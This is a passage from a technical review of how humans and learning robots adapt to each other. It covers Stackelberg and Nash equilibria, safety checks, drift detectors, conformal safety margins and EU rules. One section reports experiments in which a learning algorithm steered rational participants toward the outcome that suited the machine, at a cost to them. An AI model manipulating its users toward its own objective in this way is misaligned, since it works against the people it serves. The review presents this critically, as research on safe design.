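c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

To find the Nash equilibrium, differentiate each side's cost with respect to its own action and set the result to zero. This gives the two best replies:

h = m/3 − 2/15

m = h

Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2.

In the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person knows that the machine will reply with m = h. Substituting this into the person's cost before minimising it gives

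c_H = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, so m is also 0.2. The costs are the same as before, but both actions have changed sign because the person now takes the machine's reply into account.

In the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine commits to a rule m = Lh. The linear term in the person's cost is then (2/15 − 22L/75)h. This term is zero when L = 5/11, so the person's best choice is h = 0. Then m = 0 too, which minimises the machine's cost.

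The machine reaches consistent conjectures by repeating a calculation. Each time, it starts from a policy m = Lh, works out how the person would respond to a change, and chooses the best slope for that response, which is (9L + 5) / (2L + 10). Starting from L = 1, this gives 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30, and the slope settles at about 1.35.

| Equilibrium | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
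| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, led by the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three ways for the machine to learn

Chasnov and colleagues ran three online experiments with this game, each with a different group of 20 people. In the first, the algorithm repeatedly moved m a fraction α of the way toward h. Each person played for 40 seconds at each of seven values of α, from 0 to 1. As α rose, people's actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. When the machine adapts quickly, moving the cursor also moves m, so people see the combined effect of both movements in the height of the bar and become leaders without knowing it.

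At α = 0, people's actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash one, and at α = 1 the reverse was true. But at α = 0 the researchers had fixed m at its Nash value of −0.2, so people only had to find the best reply to a constant. The α = 0 result therefore shows that people are good at finding best replies, but not that two learners would reach the Nash equilibrium by themselves.

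In the second experiment, the algorithm estimated how the person responded to it and used this estimate to update its rule. Trials came in pairs, and the algorithm added a small constant to its rule in one trial of each pair to see how h changed with m. Over ten rounds, play moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium toward consistent conjectures, which lowered the person's cost and raised the machine's. The shift was statistically significant in the slopes of the two sides' rules but not in their actions.

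The third algorithm used policy-gradient learning. It varied the slope of its rule between the two trials of a pair, compared its costs and moved the slope in the direction that lowered them. People's actions moved to the machine's optimum, and the machine's final costs were not significantly above the lowest possible value. According to the table, this outcome raises the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still less than at the Nash equilibrium. The final slopes differed significantly from the predicted 5/11, so the theory predicted the actions better than the slopes.

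The participants acted rationally, since they kept finding the best reply, but the algorithm used those replies to move them to the point that best met the machine's objective. It did this without estimating their cost function. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to limit such algorithms when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

The researchers saw similar shifts with costs that were not quadratic, and the third algorithm also worked from a different starting slope and with other machine optima. But each experiment lasted only 10 to 14 minutes. A person who realised that the machine was learning from their replies could try to influence it in return, and a commuter has months to realise this.

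The most important result for verification is that the same cost functions led to different outcomes depending on how the machine learned. A software update that changes only a robot's learning rate could therefore change the behaviour people settle into.

### Reaching the person's optimum

Policy-gradient learning favoured the machine, but an algorithm can also lead the pair to the outcome that is best for the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested such an algorithm in a game where the person and the machine have the same cost function, ½h² + ½m², but only the person can observe it.

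The algorithm keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions, ĥ and m̂, and improves it with two trials per round. In one trial it holds m at m̂. The person's best reply is h = 0, which becomes the new ĥ. In the other trial it plays m = m̂ + (h − ĥ), so the person can lower the cost by using the cursor to move m. The best reply is h = (ĥ − m̂)/2, which makes m = (m̂ − ĥ)/2, the new m̂.

If the estimate starts at ĥ = 0 and m̂ = 0.65, m̂ halves every round and is below 0.001 after ten rounds. By then the machine has found the optimum using only observations of the person's actions.

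The main experiment had 80 participants, ten for each of eight starting estimates. Three larger games, in which the person, the machine or both chose two numbers, had 20 participants each. The estimates converged to the person's optimum in all four games and closely matched simulations.

The researchers screened out participants who failed an attention check, which required finding a cost minimum, five times. The results therefore describe people who reliably minimise the cost on the screen. Isa and colleagues leave general conditions for convergence to future work. A person's optimum can also be unsafe, since a hurried worker might prefer a robot arm that never slows down.

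### Conditions for a pair to settle

*Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves when mutual adaptation between patient and robot converges in robot-assisted rehabilitation. In its model, the patient and the robot share one reward. Each chooses from a finite list of policies and observes only part of the state.

The patient and the robot settle at a Nash equilibrium under two conditions. First, they take turns, each finding its best policy before the other changes anything. Second, neither would choose differently if it had the information it lacks. Every change then raises the shared value, and because there are finitely many policies, the changes must eventually stop.

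They may stop in the wrong place, as an invented table of shared values shows.

| | Robot gives light support | Robot gives strong support |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pushes hard | 5 | 2 |
| Patient pushes gently | 3 | 4 |

The outcomes worth 5 and 4 are both Nash equilibria. Suppose the patient pushes hard while the robot gives strong support, which is worth 2. If the robot changes first, it switches to light support and the pair reaches 5. If the patient changes first, they start pushing gently, and the pair reaches 4 and stays there because neither can improve on it alone.

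If both change at the same moment, they move to the 3, then both change again at the next update and return to the 2, and this cycle repeats forever. Earlier work by Su and colleagues also found more oscillation when both sides update at once.

Their second theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if one row has the highest value in every column, or one column has the highest value in every row. If the 2 in the table were 4.5, pushing hard would be best whatever the robot did, and the pair would always reach the 5. When the conditions of both theorems hold, the pair reaches the equilibrium in at most two rounds.

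Su and colleagues generated 1,000 random models. Of these, 516 met the information condition and 150 met the condition for a single equilibrium. The pair reached the best equilibrium from every starting point tested in 652 models, which included every model that met both conditions. At least 502 of the 652 did not meet both conditions, so together the conditions are much stricter than necessary.

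The study involved no patients, and real patients do not signal when they have finished adapting. A designer could approximate taking turns by keeping the robot's settings fixed until the patient's behaviour stops changing. This could take a long time, since the drivers in the month-long Tesla study may still have been changing their behaviour when it ended.

### From a prediction to a safety check

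Since a pair can settle into a dangerous habit, an engineer has to turn the prediction into a safety check, which takes four steps:

1. Find every pattern that the pair could keep up in the long run, including cycles.
2. Test each pattern against the safe set.
3. Test whether each pattern is stable, meaning that a pair that strays slightly from it comes back.
4. Find a region inside the safe set that contains the starting point and that the pair cannot leave.

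The first step has to match how the robot learns. Suppose h and m in Chasnov and colleagues' game were movements toward each other, and h + m had to stay below 0.5. The Nash equilibrium, where the sum is −0.4, and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, where it is 0.4, would both meet this limit, but the point with consistent conjectures, where it is 0.65, would not. An engineer who checked only the Nash equilibrium could therefore approve a robot whose learning leads to an unsafe outcome.

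The clearance example can go through all four steps. Its rules for e and r, the centimetres of clearance that the worker and the robot arm have given up out of the 12 allowed, were

new e = 0.8e + br + 1

new r = 0.8r + be

For the values of b used here, the total always settles at 1 / (0.2 − b). Each encounter multiplies the distance between the total and this value by 0.8 + b.

| b | Resting total (cm) | Within 12 cm? | Multiplier | Stable? |
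|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 20 | No | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −10 | Yes | 1.1 | No |

The last row shows why the third step matters. With b = 0.3, there is a resting point at which the worker and the arm leave each other 10 centimetres more room than at the start. That point is safe, but a pair that starts from zero moves away from it and eventually exceeds the allowance.

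For the fourth step with b = 0.1, if the total is at most 12, the next total is at most 0.9 × 12 + 1 = 11.8. A pair that starts within the allowance therefore never leaves it.

In practice the engineer can set the robot's b but doesn't know the worker's, and records of the interaction may not reveal it. An invariant region can allow for this. Suppose the robot's b is 0.1 and the worker's could be anything from 0 to 0.15. Take the region where e is between 0 and 8 and r is between 0 and 4. From anywhere in it,

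new e ≤ 0.8 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 + 1 = 8

new r ≤ 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4

so the pair stays inside, and the total never exceeds 12. The worker's b can even change from one day to the next, as long as it stays in that range and familiarity never adds more than one centimetre per encounter. The engineer has replaced an exact model of the worker with a limit on how the worker can change, though someone still has to justify that limit.

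If the fourth step succeeds, every pattern the pair can reach is safe, so the first three steps are not strictly necessary. They are still useful because they are often easier and can show why no such region exists.

### A safe equilibrium after unsafe encounters

Now suppose the worker responds strongly to the arm (b = 0.4), while the arm hardly responds to the worker (b = 0.02). The pair has a stable resting point at e = 6.25 and r = 0.625, a total of about 6.9 centimetres, so the pair passes the first three steps.

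The maker has copied the arm's settings from another bench, where the arm had already given up 8 centimetres. The new worker starts at e = 0, so the starting total is 8 centimetres, which is also within the allowance.

| Encounter | Worker's loss, e (cm) | Arm's loss, r (cm) | Total (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
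| 8 | 10.2 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Long run | 6.25 | 0.625 | 6.9 |

The total exceeds 12 centimetres from the second encounter to the eighth. The worker quickly copies the arm's closeness, while the arm takes longer to back off. The pair would pass a safety test on the first day and another a year later.

The fourth step shows that, for this pair, the region where e is at most 10 and r is at most 2 is invariant, and the total there never exceeds 12. The problem is that the starting point lies outside this region because r is 8. If the maker resets the arm to r = 2 or less before a new worker arrives, the pair stays within the allowance throughout.

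### Pairs that never settle

Some pairs have no resting point to return to. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies games in which the state responds linearly to the players' actions and each player's cost is quadratic. Engineers use such games to model robots and automated driving. Players who plan a fixed number of steps ahead can calculate their policies backwards from the last step, and the researchers examine where this calculation leads as the number of steps grows.

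They proved that the calculation's resting points are exactly the stationary Nash equilibria of the endless game. They also proved that any cycle it enters is a periodic Nash equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a sequence of policies and none gains by deviating. They could not prove that such cycles exist, but in many randomly generated games the calculation converged to what looked like one. In others, the policies stayed within bounds without settling or repeating.

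One of these cycles has five policies. The full cycle stabilises the system, but one of its policies would multiply some deviations by about 3.2 at every step if the players kept using it. A system like this could be stable over a full cycle and still leave the safe set partway through.

The theorems assume that the dynamics and costs are known and fixed, and that every step of the calculation has a unique solution. The cycles arise while the players are planning, not while they learn from one encounter to the next, so they are most relevant to robots that plan by repeatedly solving the same kind of game, and less relevant to people's habits.

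In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that learning can produce cycles. He studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's past behaviour, and found a game with three options per player in which the players never reach the only Nash equilibrium and instead cycle through six combinations of options.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) shows how to tell which cycles are stable under a continuous version of fictitious play and under the replicator dynamic, in which options that do better than average become more common. A cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other. The test multiplies together one matrix for each switch in the cycle and examines the largest eigenvalue of the product. A cycle is always stable if, at every point on it, the only switch that benefits a player is the next one in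 the cycle.

A cycle can arise in an invented version of the merge where the driver can make room or close the gap, and the car can wait or push in. If the driver makes room, the car does better by pushing in. This annoys the driver, who then prefers to close the gap, so the car does better by waiting. Once the car waits, the driver is happy to make room again. Every cycle includes the dangerous combination, in which the car pushes in while the driver closes the gap.

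When each player has only two options, their average behaviour in fictitious play approaches a Nash equilibrium even though they keep switching, so averages would again hide the cycle. In Shapley's longer cycle, the time spent on each combination grows by a constant factor with each repetition. A human and robot adapting this way could behave the same for months before switching, so a long period without change would not prove that they had reached an equilibrium.

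These theorems apply to games with a finite number of options and fixed payoffs, and to players who follow one of the two learning rules exactly, which real drivers may not do.

Engineers may be able to bound a system's long-run behaviour even when they cannot tell which pattern will emerge. Prytula (2026), in *Global attractors and fast-slow reduction for finite-state actor-critic mean dynamics*, does this for a learning system such as a product recommender. The model has three parts that affect one another: the system's policy, its estimates of how valuable each choice is, and how users are spread across a finite number of states. Prytula proves that from any starting point, all three end up in a fixed bounded set and stay there, whether they settle, cycle or do something more complicated. The proof is formalised in Lean.

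The theorem requires limits on the policy's parameters, a regularisation term that keeps the value estimates from growing, and users whose response changes smoothly with the policy. If B is the largest possible reward signal and λ is the strength of the regularisation, the size of these estimates eventually stays below 2B/λ or 1, whichever is larger.

This is a good model for the fourth step, but the region Prytula constructs includes every possible distribution of users, so it limits only what the algorithm can do. A similar proof for the robot arm would also have to limit what the worker does, as the range for b did.

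Prytula also proves that engineers can treat users as already settled if users respond much faster than the robot's policy changes. This simplification might suit a robot that is updated monthly and whose users adapt within days, but not one that learns at every encounter while people take weeks to change.

### Whether people have a cost that engineers can know

In the University of Washington experiments, the researchers defined the person's cost function and displayed its value as a bar on the screen. A commuter has no such display, and may care about time, safety and fair treatment in proportions that nobody has measured. Without the commuter's cost function, an engineer cannot calculate the equilibrium.

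Chasnov and colleagues reply that people kept responding optimally under every rule the machine used, which suggests the results may extend to people who roughly optimise something of their own. They also point out that their algorithms learn directly from people's actions and do not require the cost function.

Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost a key limitation. They used one so they would know exactly what participants were minimising, which gave the clearest test of the algorithm. They plan to test the algorithm on assisted walking, where people are known to minimise their energy use, which researchers can measure from their breathing. In most human-robot interaction the cost is unknown. The algorithm could still run, but researchers would have no optimum to compare its result with.

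The algorithms don't need to know the cost, which helps designers more than verifiers. A machine can find its own optimum by trial and error with a real person, but an engineer who wants to predict where the pair will settle needs either the cost or good measurements of how people respond. Small errors in those measurements can change the prediction a great deal. In the clearance example, raising b from 0.1 to 0.15 doubles the resting total.

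People who only roughly minimise their cost also settle within a range instead of at a point. When the machine copies the person's action, the person's cost is 0.080 at h = 0.2 and 0.084 at h = 0.1 or h = 0.3. Someone who doesn't notice a 5% difference could stop anywhere from h = 0.1 to h = 0.3, so the engineer should test that whole range. Chasnov and colleagues displayed the square root of the cost to make small differences easier to see, but people don't have this help outside the laboratory. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of the display.

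Some evidence comes from tasks in which people physically feel the effort their actions require. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) reports on movement games in which pairs of people competed for control and tried to save effort. Most pairs settled at Nash equilibria, while individuals who played both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. This supports the Nash prediction for separate players, though both players were human.

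In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) had thirty people follow a moving target while wearing a motorised wrist exoskeleton. The robot inferred from each person's movements how they balanced accuracy against effort, then calculated a Nash equilibrium for the next moments and acted on it. The interaction stayed stable and took less human effort, and the robot identified individual patterns of behaviour that were consistent over time. People also changed how they moved when the researchers changed the level of assistance.

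This answers part of the objection, because nobody told the robot how much each person valued accuracy or effort. But the researchers still chose the target and assumed that people trade off error and effort according to a particular formula. A commuter has no assigned target and may start to care more about being cut off after it has happened a few times.

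## Monitoring and re-checking after deployment

If a commuter's priorities can shift after a few bad merges, a prediction of the behaviour the commuter and the car will settle into can go out of date even if nobody changes the car. Engineers can't observe those priorities directly, but they can record how much room the commuter leaves at each merge and check the car again when that changes.

### Monitoring for harm and monitoring the assumption

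A runtime monitor can look for the bad event itself, or it can test whether people still behave as the safety proof assumes.

In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) built a monitor for harm and ran it on a small electric car in an indoor test area. The monitor takes about a tenth of a second to compute where the car could be over the next three seconds, then compares this region with a pedestrian's predicted path. If the two overlap, the car brakes. The software predicts the path by picking the most likely of three goals: crossing in front of the car, or walking alongside its path in either direction. Du and colleagues tested only cases in which this prediction was correct, and they point out that a monitor is needed most when the prediction is wrong. If regular pedestrians stopped fitting any of the three goals, the system would not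 detect the change.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a monitor that uses Bayesian inference to judge, during use, whether the robot's learned model of a person could be adjusted to explain what the person is doing. The robot then changes its behaviour according to how much it can trust the model.

Monitoring the assumption can give a much earlier warning than monitoring only the bad event. Suppose that the clearance a worker leaves beside a robot arm follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 50 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. The bad event, a clearance below 10 centimetres, happens about once in 31,600 encounters. If the mean falls to 45 centimetres, it happens about once in 4,300, roughly seven times as often. At 40 encounters a day, a monitor that detects only the bad event would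 then take about five months, on average, to record one. A good detector can find the fall in the mean within a day, because the fall affects every encounter, including the harmless ones.

Engineers still need the monitor for harm, because a fault in the robot can hurt someone who is behaving exactly as the proof assumes.

Some assumptions are about things no sensor can measure, such as trust, so engineers need a measurable substitute. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that track where drivers look and suggest a break if their eyes stop moving. George and colleagues found a possible substitute in their simulator. The more a driver and the car pushed against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. But the 24 drivers came from one university and each took part for only 90 minutes, so the study cannot show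 whether steering forces would track a change in the same driver over months.

### A detector for shrinking clearance

A cumulative-sum detector adds up small departures from an expected value until they amount to something that chance would rarely produce. Let yₖ be the clearance in centimetres at encounter k. The detector starts with S₀ = 0 and updates a running sum:

Sₖ = max { 0, Sₖ₋₁ + (50 − yₖ)/10 − 0.25 }

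The fraction measures how far the clearance fell short of 50 centimetres, in standard deviations. The allowance of 0.25 keeps small shortfalls from increasing the sum, and the maximum stops the sum from falling below zero, so a long careful period cannot offset a later decline. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 8.

If the first clearance is 44 centimetres, the sum rises to 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A clearance of 52 then brings it back to zero. The next two clearances, 41 and 38, raise it to 0.65 and then 1.60. None of these clearances is dangerous, but the sum keeps growing if they stay this low.

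After the mean falls to 45 centimetres, each encounter adds an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the sum, so the sum should reach 8 after about 32 encounters. The true average number of encounters is slightly lower because the sum cannot go negative. The statistics company SAS publishes tables of these averages, which are valid for independent, normally distributed observations.

| Mean clearance | Average encounters until an alarm |
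|---|---|
| 50 cm (no change) | 737 |
| 47.5 cm | 84 |
| 45 cm | 29 |
| 40 cm | 11 |

The first row gives the false alarms. For one worker with 40 encounters a day, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 18 working days, which seems tolerable. A factory with 50 such workers would have nearly three a day. Raising the threshold to 10 would reduce this to about one a day, but the detector would then need 37 encounters instead of 29 to detect the fall to 45 centimetres.

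Real clearances are unlikely to be independent. A tired worker may lean in all afternoon, for example, and runs of similar values cause more false alarms. The expected value can also be wrong. An estimate from only 25 encounters has a standard error of 2 centimetres. If the estimate is 2.5 centimetres too high, the detector will raise an alarm about every 84 encounters even though the worker's behaviour has not changed.

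It is safer to take the expected value from the proof than from the worker's early behaviour. If the proof assumes a mean of 50 centimetres, a worker who drifts from 60 to 50 does not invalidate the proof.

### Drift too slow to detect

People may change gradually instead of all at once. Knoth's documentation for the statistical function *xDcusum.arl* reproduces averages that Gan calculated in 1992 for a detector with the same allowance and threshold. The last column below converts them to the clearance example.

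| Fall in mean clearance per encounter | Average encounters until an alarm | Mean clearance lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 52 | 5.2 cm |
| 0.1 mm | 187 | 1.9 cm |
| 0.01 mm | 475 | 0.5 cm |

At the slowest rate, the alarm is hard to distinguish from the false alarms that would occur every 737 encounters anyway. An engineer who investigates will find that the worker has moved half a centimetre closer and will probably dismiss the alarm.

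This does little harm if the engineer leaves the expected value alone, because the shortfall keeps growing and the alarms become more frequent. Updating the expected value to match recent behaviour is dangerous. Suppose the detector compares each clearance with the average of the previous 100. If clearance shrinks by 0.1 millimetres per encounter, that average is only about half a centimetre, or 0.05 standard deviations, above the current mean. The difference is well below the allowance of 0.25, so the detector does not register the change, even though clearance falls by 10 centimetres every 1,000 encounters.

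### Responding to an alarm

Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that stating assumptions explicitly helps engineers design systems that degrade gracefully when people violate those assumptions. The robot arm, for example, could stop learning and switch to a worst-case safety filter, which does not depend on the worker's habits. The arm would then be slower but still useful.

Engineers would next have to find the cause. The detector shows that clearance has shrunk, but the worker, the arm or a newly placed shelf could have caused this. They can turn off the arm's learning and see whether the clearance keeps shrinking. They can then adjust the arm, retrain the worker or verify the arm again under a wider assumption.

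The robot's response to an alarm also affects what people learn. If the arm slows down whenever a worker crowds it, the worker may crowd it more. Engineers should therefore include the fallback behaviour when they analyse how the worker and robot adapt to each other.

### Setting a margin from data

A detector gives a warning but does not determine how much room the robot should leave in the meantime. Conformal methods set that margin from past prediction errors. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, March 2026) presents a version that controls the average size of the errors the margin fails to cover.

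Their safety filter calculates a value for each action the robot could take, and an action is safe if its value is zero or more. The value depends on what the person does next, which the filter has to predict, so the filter only allows actions whose predicted value is at least a margin λ. For each past moment i, let eᵢ be the gap between the true and predicted values. The uncovered error is

Lᵢ(λ) = max { 0, eᵢ − λ }

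The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average of these uncovered errors, plus a correction for limited data, at or below a chosen level α. More recent time steps get more weight. For example, suppose the past errors are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and α is 0.05. With equal weights and no correction, λ is 0.45, because only the last error exceeds it, by 0.25, and the average is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05.

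Gonzales and colleagues calculated the margins offline. They trained a model of human movement on recordings of pedestrians with no robots present. They then used the model to simulate people around a robot that followed a nominal policy, an ordinary safety filter with no extra margin. They used the simulations to work out the best margin at each moment, and trained a small neural network to predict it from features of the situation, such as how close the person is. During use, the network raises the margin when the person is hard to predict and lowers it otherwise.

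They tested the method in simulation with 500 runs through a crowd and 100 head-on meetings with one person.

| Scenario and filter | Collisions | Runs with a safety-limit violation | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, no extra margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| One person, no extra margin | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100% |
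| One person, fixed margin | 0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| One person, adaptive margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |

The adaptive margin prevented most of the collisions and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs, which the fixed margin rarely did. But it did not reach the intended 99% safety level. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that predicts the margin.

Even a filter that met the target might not be safe enough, because the theorem covers only one time step. A head-on meeting lasted 80 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, at least one step would fail in about 55% of meetings.

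The theorem also shows how sensitive the method is to changes in people's behaviour. It adds a buffer of (α + β)/γ to the margin, where γ is the acceptable chance of failure per step and β measures how far the situations in use differ from the calibration data. With α and γ both at 0.01, the buffer is 1 if nothing has changed and 2 if β is 0.01. The margin adapts to the situation, but the rule that sets it is fixed at calibration. Gonzales and colleagues say that β is difficult to compute in practice and that their filters will perform worse if behaviour shifts after deployment.

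### When people respond to the new margin

The margin itself can cause such a shift, because a new margin changes the robot's behaviour and people respond to that change, as the simulated pedestrian did when the car took a new route. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changing social norms and couplings between agents among the reasons engineers cannot simply reuse old calibration data.

The resulting error can go in either direction, as Binny and Dixit found with simulated vehicles. The table shows how often a vehicle's true position fell outside the region that the calibration predicted.

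| Simulation and method | Outside the region | Target | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0.3% | 15% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 15% | 96.5% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 40.4% | 10% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated in rounds | 11.0% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 7.1% | 10% | 97.0% |

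In a simulation with two vehicles, a single calibration made the car so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, but in a simulation with three, a single calibration missed its target by a factor of four. Only one vehicle used a margin in the first simulation, while all three did in the second. The vehicles' responses to each other may therefore explain the reversal, although the extra vehicle could also have contributed.

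Recalibrating in rounds brought the error rate close to the target, but the process did not always settle. With three vehicles, the method met its stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit let it continue without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again, so a system can pass a re-check when its margins have only temporarily stopped changing.

Recalibrating after every round is not enough, because the new margin is based on the robot's previous behaviour. In the car and pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, when the car recalibrated this way, the pedestrian at first stayed inside the predicted circle in almost no encounters. The rate recovered only once the circle's radius had stabilised.

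When people become less predictable, the extra margin in their own method makes the radius grow by more than the data alone suggest. Suppose one of their simulated drones has settled at a radius of 1.02 metres, and new data call for 1.31. With the sensitivity of 0.6 that they used for the drones, the next radius is

(1.31 − 0.6 × 1.02) / 0.4 ≈ 1.75 metres

The theory guarantees convergence of the radius only when this sensitivity is below one third. The drones' radius settled anyway, but engineers could not have relied on that in advance.

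### What a long-run average promises

Adaptive conformal methods correct the margin continuously, so they do not need to model people's responses. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) traces the approach to Gibbs and Candès, who in 2021 proposed re-estimating a single parameter as new data arrive.

A simplified version shows why it works. Suppose a robot should keep the person within its predicted region in 90% of encounters. After each miss, it widens the margin by 9 centimetres, and after every other encounter, it narrows the margin by 1 centimetre. If m of 1,000 encounters are misses, the total change in the margin is

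9m − (1,000 − m) = 10m − 1,000 centimetres

If the margin ends within 100 centimetres of where it started, m must be between 90 and 110, so the miss rate is between 9% and 11%. This holds whatever the person does, including changing habits, responding to the margin or trying to defeat it.

However, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. If the robot uses one margin for ten workers with equal numbers of encounters, it could meet the 10% target even if that margin were too small for one worker every time and never too small for the other nine. The margin also shrinks during a long calm period, so it is smallest just before an unexpected movement ends that period.

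Other recent methods have the same limitation. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, AdaptNC adjusts both the margin and the way it scores errors, but guarantees only the long-run average. Gonzales and colleagues criticise a rival safety filter on similar grounds and argue that people near a robot need a guarantee at each time step.

An adaptive margin is also a form of robot learning. If the arm moves closer after every calm encounter and the worker treats this as normal, clearance can slowly shrink, as in the earlier example. A fixed minimum, such as the worst-case stopping distance, would keep the margin from shrinking too far.

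### Limits on learning and triggers for a new check

Re-checking requires a limit on how much learning may change the robot before engineers check it again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' analysis suggests how to set one. They bound the change in other agents' paths by multiplying the change in the robot's actions by a sensitivity constant. Suppose people's paths shift by at most 0.5 metres for each metre per second of change in the robot's speed, and the last check left 0.2 metres to spare. The robot may then change its speed by up to 0.4 metres per second before it needs a new check. Engineers should measure this change from the version they last checked, because several small updates could together exceed the limit even if no single update does.

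Drift in human behaviour needs separate triggers for re-checking, because this limit covers only changes in the robot. An alarm from one worker's detector should start a check for that worker, while alarms from several workers in the same week suggest a common cause, such as a new production target. A new partner should also trigger a check, because the robot may have learned a convention that the new partner does not know. A check on a fixed date can catch drift that the detectors miss.

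Each check needs fresh data. With the 10% failure target and 95% confidence that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used, their formula requires at least 150 encounters with the current version of the robot. They used 1,000 per round for the car. At 40 encounters a day, one worker would need 25 days to provide that many, and the worker's behaviour might change again in that time.

### Long trials and staged release

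The triggers work better if engineers already know what kinds of drift to expect, which requires trials that follow the same people for months. These trials need more people than the existing studies had. The month-long Tesla study had 14 participants. If one person in 20 develops a dangerous habit, a trial of that size has a 49% chance of including nobody who does. A trial needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

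A good trial would also include the comparisons described earlier. Some participants would use a robot with its learning turned off, and everyone would take a skill test without the robot before and after.

Manufacturers can get similar information from a staged release if each stage lasts long enough. Suppose 20 workers start using a robot in January and another 200 start in July. A habit that takes four months to form will appear in the first group in May, before the second group has started. One that takes nine months will appear in October, when the second group has three months' experience, which leaves six months to correct it before it appears in that group too.

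The early group must keep working with the same version of the robot as everyone else, or its experience will not predict theirs. Volunteers for an early release may also be more careful or more adventurous than later users.

### Costs and the privacy objection

The main burden of monitoring is the time it takes people. Someone has to investigate the false alarms, and the robot works more slowly in its fallback mode until they finish. If false alarms happen too often, managers will be tempted to raise the threshold or ignore the alarms.

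The more serious objection is that this monitoring is surveillance. A daily record of how close a worker stands to a machine could reveal fatigue, illness or a drinking problem, and an employer could use it to discipline or dismiss people. Workers who fear this may behave differently while the robot is recording, which would make the data less useful for safety. On the road, an automated car would have to recognise the same driver every morning, perhaps from a number plate, and commuters have not agreed to this.

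Engineers can reduce the privacy problem by storing only the latest sum for each worker, since the cumulative-sum detector doesn't need earlier measurements. But that sum can still show that a worker has become careless.

Pooling the data would protect workers' privacy better but would hide the people who most need attention. If one of 50 workers starts leaving 5 centimetres less space, the average falls by only a millimetre, or 0.01 standard deviations, and the pooled detector would almost certainly miss it. Workers and employers would therefore have to agree on who can see individual alarms and what they may do with them.

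### What the rules require

European law addresses changes in a machine after sale more directly than changes in the people who use it. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 2027. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning.

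The regulation covers people's behaviour mainly under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer who can predict that workers will lean closer to a robot arm they have grown used to should therefore allow for it. The assessment depends on what the manufacturer can foresee, so it could miss a habit that only appears after months of use.

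The EU's AI Act has three relevant provisions for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. Mutual adaptation could fit this description, because a robot's actions change people, whose actions then become its input. But the wording is about bias, and it does not cover a robot with fixed software whose users adapt to it.

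Article 43 lets a system keep learning without a new conformity assessment if the provider defined the changes in advance and documented them. This resembles the limit on learning described above, but the article has no equivalent for changes in users.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which could reveal human drift that affects performance. The article mentions interaction with other AI systems but does not specifically require providers to track how users' behaviour changes. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

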